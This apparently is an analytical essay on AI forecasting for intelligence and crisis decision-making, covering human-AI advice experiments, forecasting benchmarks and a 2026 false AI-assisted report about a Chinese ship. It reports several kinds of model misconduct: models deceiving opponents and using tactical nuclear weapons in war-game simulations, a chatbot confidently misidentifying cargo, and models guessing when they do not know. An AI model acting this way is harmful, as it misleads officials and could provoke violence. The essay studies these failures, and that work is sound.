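Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, found the same pattern when they compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem, the rule used above to combine the evidence with base rates. Neither method made people more accurate, but correcting and averaging their answers produced large gains. An agency can do both with a spreadsheet, and can easily do the same with AI forecasts as long as it asks for a probability for every possibility.

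Training can also help. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught 43 analysts to lay out problems as branching counts. For the border example, an analyst would imagine 1,000 build-ups, of which 100 lead to attacks, and note that blood arrives in 90 of those 100. After brief instruction, the analysts' probabilities followed Bayes' theorem more closely. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the share who consistently chose the option they had called more likely rose from 53% to 83%. Mandel tested the analysts immediately after teaching them, so some of the gain may come from practice, and the gain may not last.

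### The case for structure

Defenders of structured techniques have a reasonable reply to these results. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* argues that critics misunderstand the purpose of the techniques, which are tools for thinking. Even if they barely improve accuracy, they let a commander see the assumptions and alternatives behind a judgment, and they help reviewers later find where it went wrong.

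This is a good argument for recording one's reasoning, but the British trial casts doubt on whether ACH produces a reliable record. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the ratings consistently across the evidence, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match the matrix they had completed. A reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood how those nine analysts reached their answers.

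Gustafson also suggests that rigorous use of structured techniques may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine when the French and Germans did not. The techniques may have helped, but secret reports of Russian plans also did, and the Americans presumably had the same techniques when they misjudged how the war would go.

A stronger defence is that the trials barely tested thinking of explanations, which may be the most valuable step. The British analysts received a list of four tribes, and nearly everyone in both groups considered all four. In 1973, a group that had to list alternatives might have taken a limited Egyptian attack on Israel more seriously. Agencies could test this step by giving analysts a case without a list of explanations and counting how often they think of the true one.

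The psychologist Gary Klein thinks strict procedures can make this creative work harder. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018), he said analysts had told him some of their main successes came from breaking the rules. He also described an analyst who saw that Germany might reunify, but the published version carried so many caveats that it hardly resembled the original argument. Klein's evidence is anecdotal, and analysts who broke the rules and were wrong had less reason to tell him about it. But his German example shows that an agency can lose a correct idea in review.

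### Do numbers make leaders reckless?

In survey experiments reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) showed national security professionals the chances in a hypothetical decision as either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information. Many officials have worried about the opposite effect, that a precise probability will make leaders too confident.

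Critics had feared the opposite. One possible explanation is that a vague phrase lets readers imagine the odds they want, as President Kennedy may have done with "a fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

More caution is not always better, though, because a leader may hesitate even when the chance of success is above the decision threshold. The experiment shows the direction in which numbers shifted people's choices, but not whether those choices improved.

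When participants estimated the probabilities themselves, however, using numbers instead of words made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate participants. An official who has to write down her own number before seeing an AI forecast may therefore start with an extreme one. A brief warning about overconfidence might help, since Friedman's two-minute lesson slightly improved officials' scores.

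Leaders can also ignore a number. In the mid-1970s Zvi Lanir, an Israeli official, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tried to interest Israel's foreign ministry in numerical estimates. As Kahneman later told it, they warned that the failure of peace talks would raise the chance of war with Syria by 10 percentage points, and the foreign minister thought this was a small difference. He might have been more impressed if they had put the increase in terms of expected deaths. If a war would kill 5,000 people, a 10-point rise in its probability means 500 more expected deaths.

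### People advised by AI

People can rely on an AI system too much or too little. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both errors in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser sounded also affected how much people relied on it. A short introductory course could therefore make officials more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. However, the participants were ordinary citizens, and no lives depended on whether they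 identified the aircraft correctly.

Professionals may instead give an algorithm's advice too little weight. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave forecasting questions and an algorithm's advice to members of the public and to people who worked in US national security. The professionals took less notice of the advice than the public did and were less accurate as a result. The study predates ChatGPT, and many officials have since become used to asking a chatbot for help.

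Advice from language models can improve forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. One chatbot followed the methods of superforecasters, another had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group used a weaker model that did not give forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved people's accuracy by about a quarter compared with the control group.

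Surprisingly, the badly instructed assistant helped about as much as the good one, but one unusual question strongly affected this result. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The bad assistant was still useful, perhaps because it supplied relevant facts. The experiment used only six questions, so it can't show how either assistant would perform on a range of military crises.

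People often copy a model's mistakes even when it is clearly wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had received 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice from an AI. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Officials may copy forecasts even more often, because they have no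 image to check them against.

Keeping a person in charge of an AI does not guarantee a better answer than the person or the AI would give alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person alone did better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone did better.

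This is probably because people are poor at choosing when to overrule a better adviser. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and an official reverses 20 of its 100 answers. If she picks them at random, on average she corrects four errors and introduces 16, and accuracy falls to 68%. To improve on the model, she has to be right about more than half of her reversals. An official with a secret report that the model hasn't seen may well manage that, but one with only a feeling that the answer is wrong probably won't.

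An agency can test how its officials respond to AI forecasts by giving them forecasts about past events, some with planted errors, and recording which ones they reject. The score should include the correct forecasts they reject, because an official who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also let language models run imaginary countries without human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations, all controlled by copies of the same model in each run. Each nation could negotiate, trade, build weapons or attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

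That study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices but differed on individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions. When a model simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers were implausibly polite and agreed too readily.

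Those models are now very old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed.

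In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions or surrendered. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down.

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every simulated crisis game that had no fixed end, but it became much more aggressive and won most of its games when there was a deadline. A test without deadlines would have made it look safe. Real ultimatums have deadlines, so an agency that tests a model for use in crises should include them in its tests.

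Payne's result of 20 out of 21 does not imply a 95% chance of nuclear use in a real crisis. The models were competing to win a simulation in which no real population would suffer, and they may have treated it as a strategy game. No people played the same games for comparison, though Reid Pauly's study of past American war games, *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), found that human players were generally very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against how people are known to reason.

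Small changes to the instructions can also make models less aggressive. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) made two simple changes to Rivera and colleagues' game, both of which ordinary users could make, and escalation fell substantially. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their result is encouraging as long as nobody changes the instructions to make the model more aggressive.

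Another danger is using a simulation as a forecast. Suppose an official has a model play Iran's leaders 100 times, and they attack in 60 of the games. That result shows how often the model's simulated leaders attack under these instructions. The chance that Iran will attack could be 5% or 90%, and running another thousand games would not help the official estimate it. The games may still help analysts find moves that nobody had considered. If one of 100 simulated Soviet leaders had put missiles in Cuba in 1962, analysts would have had a reason to look harder at the possibility.

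### What a laboratory task leaves out

Participants in most of these experiments faced little or no consequence for a wrong answer. High stakes might make people think harder, or might make them stick to the choice that is easiest to defend afterwards. An official who overrules an AI forecast and turns out to be wrong may have to explain the decision to an inquiry. That prospect, which anonymous online participants don't face, could make her follow the forecast even when she has good reason to doubt it.

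The experiments also usually leave out differences in rank. The British analysts worked alone on paper. In a cabinet room, a junior analyst who thinks a forecast is wrong may have to contradict a general who has just quoted it. Averaging works best when people form their judgments separately, so an agency should collect those judgments before the most senior person speaks.

Leaders in a crisis are also often exhausted. Most experiments last an hour or two, while the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. Tired officials may be more likely to follow advice without checking it. An AI system, which isn't affected by fatigue, could then help them greatly or introduce an error that nobody catches. Researchers could test this fairly easily by repeating an advice experiment at the end of a long military exercise.

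Experiments have the most difficulty reproducing an opponent who adapts. In the British trial's scenario, the captured man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts knew that nobody was deceiving them. In the border example, blood supplies were strong evidence of an attack because a bluffing army sent them only 30% of the time. If that army learns that its neighbour's analysts or AI systems use blood supplies as evidence, it can send them more often when it bluffs. If it sends them 90% of the time, the probability of an attack, given equal starting chances and the same evidence, falls from 50% to 28%. An AI system trained on earlier crises would still estimate 50% until someone gave it information about the enemy's change in behaviour.

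## How well AI systems forecast world events

Researchers can also test AI systems on events that have not happened yet, so the systems cannot have seen the answers. The best systems improved quickly in these live tests during 2026 and are now about as accurate as top human forecasters. Forecasters disagree about how much these results show, and few of the test questions resemble the ones a leader asks in a crisis.

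### From a question to a probability

A language model knows little about events after its training data end, so developers give it search tools and a procedure to follow. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes a system made by the company Cassi AI. To forecast whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by March, for example, the system breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether the two sides have scheduled talks, and writes search queries for them. It retrieves articles, discards the irrelevant or outdated ones, and passes the rest to several language models, each of which makes a forecast. Another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

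If people are betting on the same question in a prediction market, the market price can be read as a probability. Cassi's system compares its forecast with that price, and when the two differ greatly, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

The company xAI entered a much simpler system, which gave its Grok model the question, search tools and a way to run calculations, then averaged eight answers. The two systems were tied in January 2026, so a more elaborate procedure is not obviously better.

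The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) keeps a note containing a probability, a confidence level, the evidence on each side and the open questions. At each of up to ten steps, the model chooses an action such as a web search, reads the result and rewrites the note. The system usually runs this process five times for each question and averages the answers.

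One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. All five runs started at 50%. In one, the model lowered its forecast to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, then raised it to 65% after finding Trump's order and Google Maps' changed label. Several more searches were inconclusive. At the last step, the model took into account that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, and submitted 28%. The other four runs did not take this into account, so the average forecast was 57%. WorldAtlas did not make the change.

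The averaged forecast was much worse than the best run, with a Brier score of 0.32 instead of 0.08. But nobody could have known beforehand which run to trust, and accuracy generally improved as Murphy averaged more runs. The wide spread between runs was still a useful warning. An analyst who read all five notes would have found the point about the map images, which the 57% figure did not show.

Murphy also tried a more conventional method, in which a model rated how well each piece of evidence fitted "yes" and "no" and a formula combined the ratings. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its own probability. Readers therefore can't assume that the probability in such a note follows from the evidence listed with it.

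The main advantage of these systems is how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes one that worked through Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also finds that the systems can't open some web pages and are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability.

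### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions, half of them "dataset questions" that software generates from public data such as share prices, interest rates and counts of violent incidents. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction platforms. These more often concern one-off events and need more judgment.

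The human sample in the comparison is small and old, consisting of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The AI systems now in the ranking answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For market questions in the main ranking, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, and lower is still better. If the market price was 80% and the event happened, the market scored 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scored 0.01, which adjusts to −0.03, and one who said 70% scored 0.09, which adjusts to 0.05.

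In January 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with plausible dates ranging from January 2026 to November 2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system had become the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In a preliminary ranking that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of them.

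"Likely parity" means the institute could not find a reliable difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. A test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute acknowledged that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts weakens with time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

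### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems ("bots") with a team of professional forecasters more directly. Its staff give both the same questions at about the same time and hide the professionals' answers from the bots. They choose the ten bots on the AI team by their results on other questions, so a bot can't earn a place through luck on the questions used in the comparison.

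If b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability the humans gave, the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(b/h)

The table shows the average score for each tournament from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied. A score of −20 means, for example, that the bots gave the true outcome a probability of about 49% when the professionals gave it 60%.

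| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was equivalent to the difference between 59.8% and 60%. Its p-value was 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart about 94% of the time. The best individual humans are still slightly ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

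The spring margin of error ran from about −4.9 to 2.4, so either the professionals or the bots could still be modestly better. Metaculus also reports that the professionals did better on 64% of that tournament's questions, but that the bots' wins tended to be larger.

The professionals had three days for each question in the spring and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had 90 minutes. Metaculus did not test whether the professionals would have done nearly as well with less time. If they would not have, bots that matched their accuracy under those conditions could be the better choice when leaders need an answer in two hours.

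However, an agency should not average every model it can find. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the objection is fair. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teamwork improves accuracy. AI developers also know by now where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them.

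The Metaculus results answer much of this, because the professionals worked together, on the same questions as the bots. In July, Good Judgment still cited Metaculus as saying that its professionals led "by a large margin". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September.

Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. The market questions have included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, which is little like the judgments a foreign ministry needs. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many forecasters surveyed in early 2026 thought AI did well where data were plentiful but struggled with geopolitics. De Neufville held a similar view in 2025 but has since changed his mind. He now thinks human judgment often substitutes for analysis that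 people don't have time to do.

Separate scores for geopolitical questions would be more useful than either opinion. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) argues that existing tests seldom examine which types of question models get wrong, so the models' apparent success is hard to interpret. The spring Metaculus tournament covered 17 subjects, from cryptocurrency to nuclear risks, but compared the two teams on only 99 questions, and only a few of those can have been about war.

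The most damaging objection is that AI forecasters may not improve on the market prices they are shown. ForecastBench gives forecasters the price for each market question, and an older model, GPT-4.5, largely copied it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries will look good by luck.

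Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each result would count as significant on its own, and other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, so luck is a less convincing explanation for them. Both probably improve on the price, but only slightly.

The superforecasters saw the market prices too, so using them arguably gave the AI systems no special advantage, and the price is a sensible starting point for a forecast. But an agency asking about a secret weapons programme will often have no market to consult. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own basic models with and without the price, using an index on which 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the search tools that the best systems have, and Dominus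 had no matching test for Cassi's system, so the accuracy of Cassi's system without a price remains uncertain.

Murphy's results support the same conclusion. On past questions, his system clearly beat the base rate for dataset questions, but its improvement over the market price for market questions was small enough to be due to chance.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that in September 2025 they were 100% sure of a rate cut when the market price was in the low 90s. They were right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. A forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.006 worse, and Good Judgment Project volunteers were wrong 16% of the time when they claimed certainty.

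A new round of superforecasts would help settle the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute promised one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. For now, the Metaculus comparison is the better evidence, and it supports parity on public questions that resolve within a few months.

### What a good score means when attacks are rare

A good average score can hide useless warnings. Suppose war breaks out in 1% of weeks. A system that says 1% every week has an average Brier score of

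0.99 × (0.01 − 0)² + 0.01 × (0.01 − 1)² = 0.0099

This is close to perfect, but the system says 1% in the week of the invasion too.

Now suppose another system sounds an alarm before 90% of attacks, but also in 5% of quiet weeks. In 10,000 weeks there will be 100 attacks and 9,900 quiet weeks, so the system will sound 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

90/(90 + 495) ≈ 15%

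An alarm from the system means a 15% chance of attack, though a leader who hears that it "catches 90% of attacks" could easily think the chance is 90%. A 15% chance may still be enough to act on. If missing an attack is nine times as harmful as responding to a false alarm, the leader should respond whenever the chance of attack is above 10%, which includes every alarm.

That would mean about three alarms a year, with a correct one roughly every two years. Leaders might well stop responding, as Betts feared. For half of the alarms to be correct, the system would have to raise false alarms in only about 0.9% of quiet weeks while still catching 90% of attacks. A second alarm from an equally accurate system would raise the chance of war from 15% to 77% if the two systems made independent errors, but models that read the same news don't make independent errors.

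Using this alarm barely improves a forecaster's Brier score. A forecaster who used it properly would say about 15% when it sounded and 0.1% when it didn't, and would average 0.0086 instead of the constant forecast's 0.0099. The improvement is less than a tenth of the superforecasters' lead over AI in January 2026. On Metaculus's score, which is more sensitive to rare events, the alarm would beat the constant forecast by about 2.3 points a week, nearly twice the professionals' lead in the spring. An official choosing a warning system should therefore ask how many past attacks it detected and how often it gave false alarms, as well as how it ranks.

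Very low probabilities need a separate check. Murphy's system never submits a figure below 2%. If the true risk is 1%, a 2% forecast is twice as high as it should be, but this worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, so a developer trying to climb a ranking has little reason to fix it. A leader who would evacuate an embassy at 1.5%, however, could order an evacuation because of the error.

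Testing an alarm on one border would take decades, because at this rate 20 attacks would occur over about 38 years. An agency that followed 40 such borders could expect 20 attacks in a year. But the test would measure the alarm's average performance across all 40, and the alarm might work badly on the border that mattered most.

### Forecasts of what an action would do

The main tests contain few conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, but as of November the institute's next test of them was a few months away.

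A model trained on past attacks can wrongly attribute the fall of already weak regimes to bombing, and its forecasts about alerts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model is trained on 200 past crises, 100 with a high threat of attack and 100 with a low one. Governments put their forces on alert in 80 of the high-threat crises and 20 of the low-threat ones.

| Crises | Attacks after an alert | Attacks without an alert |
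|---|---|---|
| High threat | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Low threat | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Attacks were less common after an alert in both high-threat and low-threat crises. But a model that ignored the level of threat would correctly predict a 33% chance of attack after an alert and 18% without one, and a leader might conclude that alerts provoke attacks. The overall rate is higher after alerts because governments mostly called them when the danger was already high.

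The remedy is to compare crises that were alike before the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to work through, but not for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, according to Alexander, though no study shows how well it works. A model can't account for a factor that nobody recorded, such as one leader's private threat to another.

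Researchers can't rerun history to check a causal forecast, but they can rerun a game. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that lets them return to a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) introduces a forecasting benchmark based on simulated worlds. Such tests can show whether a system confuses causes with coincidences, but not whether it understands a particular foreign government, whose rules nobody has written down.

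Agencies could also write many more practice questions of their own. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) presents an AI system that writes forecasting questions and later determines the answers. Only about 4% of its questions were unusable. The paper describes conditional questions as a promising next step.

### Secret evidence and deception

In the public tests, people and AI systems mostly search the same internet. An intelligence agency would also give a model intercepted calls and agents' reports. One stolen order could make the model's forecast far better than any in a tournament, but the model may also misjudge secret reports because its training data included few of them.

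The agency's model may also be worse than the tournament winners. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. An agency that uses an older model on a secure network, or a lower reasoning setting to save money, should not expect to match the published scores.

To test a model on secret files, the agency needs cases that ended after the model's training cutoff, because its training data may otherwise include the outcome. If the model can search the web, the developers must also block news published after the forecast date. Murphy used four safeguards to keep out later information, but a check still found some in 1.5% of the retained search results.

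Public tests of AI forecasting seldom include an opponent who is trying to deceive the forecaster. One typical Metaculus question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, a number that Tesla publishes. A general planning a surprise attack, by contrast, will try to make the week before the attack look normal.

The standard instructions Metaculus gives its own bots could make this kind of deception more effective. Metaculus tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for a tournament in which 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved "no", but it is close to the assumption that misled Israeli analysts in October 1973. An agency could run its model with and without that instruction and investigate any large differences between the forecasts.

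An enemy could also manipulate the model's sources by planting articles about a harmless exercise or betting against war in a small prediction market to push the price down. Before relying on a system, the agency could add false articles to its search results and measure how far the forecast moves.

### Forecasts that change the event

Tesla's deliveries don't depend on an AI system's forecast of them, but whether an attack happens may depend on what a leader does after reading a forecast. Suppose an attack is 60% likely if a government does nothing and 20% likely if it puts its forces on alert, and the leader will order an alert if the forecast is 40% or higher. Any forecast the leader reads will then be wrong, because a forecast of 40% or higher leads to an alert, which lowers the chance to 20%, and a lower forecast leads to no alert, which leaves the chance at 60%.

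If the alert would provoke the enemy instead, two different forecasts can both be right. Suppose the chance of attack is 20% without an alert and 60% with one. A forecast of 20% is correct if it leads the leader not to order an alert, and a forecast of 60% is correct if it leads the leader to order one. A system that always gave the higher number in such crises would look perfectly calibrated while making wars more likely.

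In both cases the system should give the leader two forecasts, one for each choice. This also makes the scores fairer. If a 60% warning leads to an alert that prevents the attack, a single forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.36, although the warning worked. If the system instead forecasts a 60% chance of attack without an alert and 20% with one, the agency can score only the 20% forecast, which gets 0.04.

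## AI-written intelligence in use: the Chinese ship report of 2026

Forecasting tournaments can't show what happens when an analyst asks a chatbot about a secret during a war. Only one such case is public in any detail. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how a false AI-assisted report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran that spring.

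### From a manifest to aircraft in the air

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees US commando forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account, the analyst gave a chatbot some intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a regional headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications from classified databases and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

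The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were in the air.

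Officials only then looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

### What is still unknown

All four sources are anonymous. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not say where the ship was going. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

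It is also unclear from the accounts whether the chatbot searched the classified databases itself or the analyst pasted in the intercepts. Pasting them into a public chatbot would have been a security breach as well as an error. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so knowing which kind the analyst used might not explain the mistake.

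It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented the components (a hallucination), or it may have seen a real item on the manifest, such as a pump that a factory or a weapons programme could use, and drawn the wrong conclusion. Most US agencies made the second kind of mistake about Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002. A search of the manifest would expose an invented item, but only someone who knows nuclear equipment could correct a wrong conclusion about a real one.

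Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they all relied on CNN, so they count as one source, like Curveball's many reports. At least one introduced an error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered the problem, but CNN said officials discovered it in a report the analyst had written. The Post's version makes it look as if the analysts' own checks had worked.

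Three senior Democratic senators soon asked for an investigation. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and wanted inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the records. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but the letter cites only public reports and refers to a "potential" hallucination, so it doesn't independently confirm CNN's account. By early December neither agency appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the story, and no inspector general seems to have published findings.

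The basic account is believable because four people described the episode and the Pentagon did not dispute it. "Almost started a war" is one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with a diplomatic protest, or the crew might have resisted and someone might have been killed.

### A claim about the present

The report was about what was already in the ship's hold, so it was not a forecast. A good score on ForecastBench would therefore have been weak evidence that the chatbot could read a manifest correctly. An agency that wants to use the same model for forecasting and for identifying cargo needs to test it on both tasks.

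Claims about the present are often easier to check than forecasts. Someone could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest or asked a nuclear engineer about it. The United States could also have asked China to allow an inspection, as it did in 1993 after accusing a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China might have refused an inspection during the 2026 war, but asking would have been far less dangerous than an armed boarding.

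None of the public accounts mentions a likelihood or a level of analytic confidence in the report, but the text is secret and may have contained both. If it simply stated that the ship was carrying the components, commanders could not tell how strong the case was. Suppose seizing an innocent ship would be four times as harmful as letting a guilty one go. Seizing the ship is then justified only if the chance that it is guilty is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A commander who reads "the ship is carrying nuclear components" may take the chance to be close to 100% and order the boarding, while one who reads "probably (about 60%), low confidence, based on a chatbot's reading of a manifest" should hold off and have someone check.

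A cargo ship is slow, so a few hours of checking would usually do little harm. The exception is a ship about to reach port, where its crew could unload the evidence. CNN's account does not rule out that this ship was about to reach port.

### When a chatbot guesses

A chatbot should report when it cannot identify a cargo, but it may guess instead. A model's guessing rate is how often it gives an answer when it doesn't have the right one. Newer models are less likely to make up results but can still be wrong, according to The Maritime Executive.

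A guessing rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of a model's answers are wrong, because the model also answers the questions it does know. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest, the share of its answers that are wrong is

(1 − k)g/(k + (1 − k)g)

The table shows this calculation for three made-up guessing rates, first on a subject where the model can correctly answer 70% of the questions without guessing, then on one where it can answer only 20%.

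| Guessing rate | Wrong answers if it knows 70% | Wrong answers if it knows 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 11% | 55% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% |

The last column is probably closer to intelligence work, since agencies spend much of their effort on what other governments hide. An analyst who has come to trust a chatbot on ordinary questions could badly overestimate it on secret ones.

We can't use these invented figures to estimate how likely the error about the ship was, and nobody has publicly identified the model the analyst used. The analyst's chatbot also had documents to work from, which should reduce guessing if the answer is in them. But an agency can measure how often a model guesses when working with the agency's own files by including manifests with too little information to identify the cargo and counting how often the model names a cargo anyway.

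### An official-looking report

Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. No source is quoted as saying that the format persuaded the commanders, who may have been reacting to the word "nuclear". The format is still a plausible explanation, because a well-formatted report used to be some evidence that a trained person had prepared it carefully.

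Suppose 90% of carefully prepared reports look professional and only 20% of careless ones do. A reader who starts with even odds that a report is careful should raise that estimate to 82% if the report looks professional. If AI makes every report look professional, the estimate should stay at 50%. Readers who learned their habits before chatbots will still treat a professional format as evidence of care, even though it no longer is.

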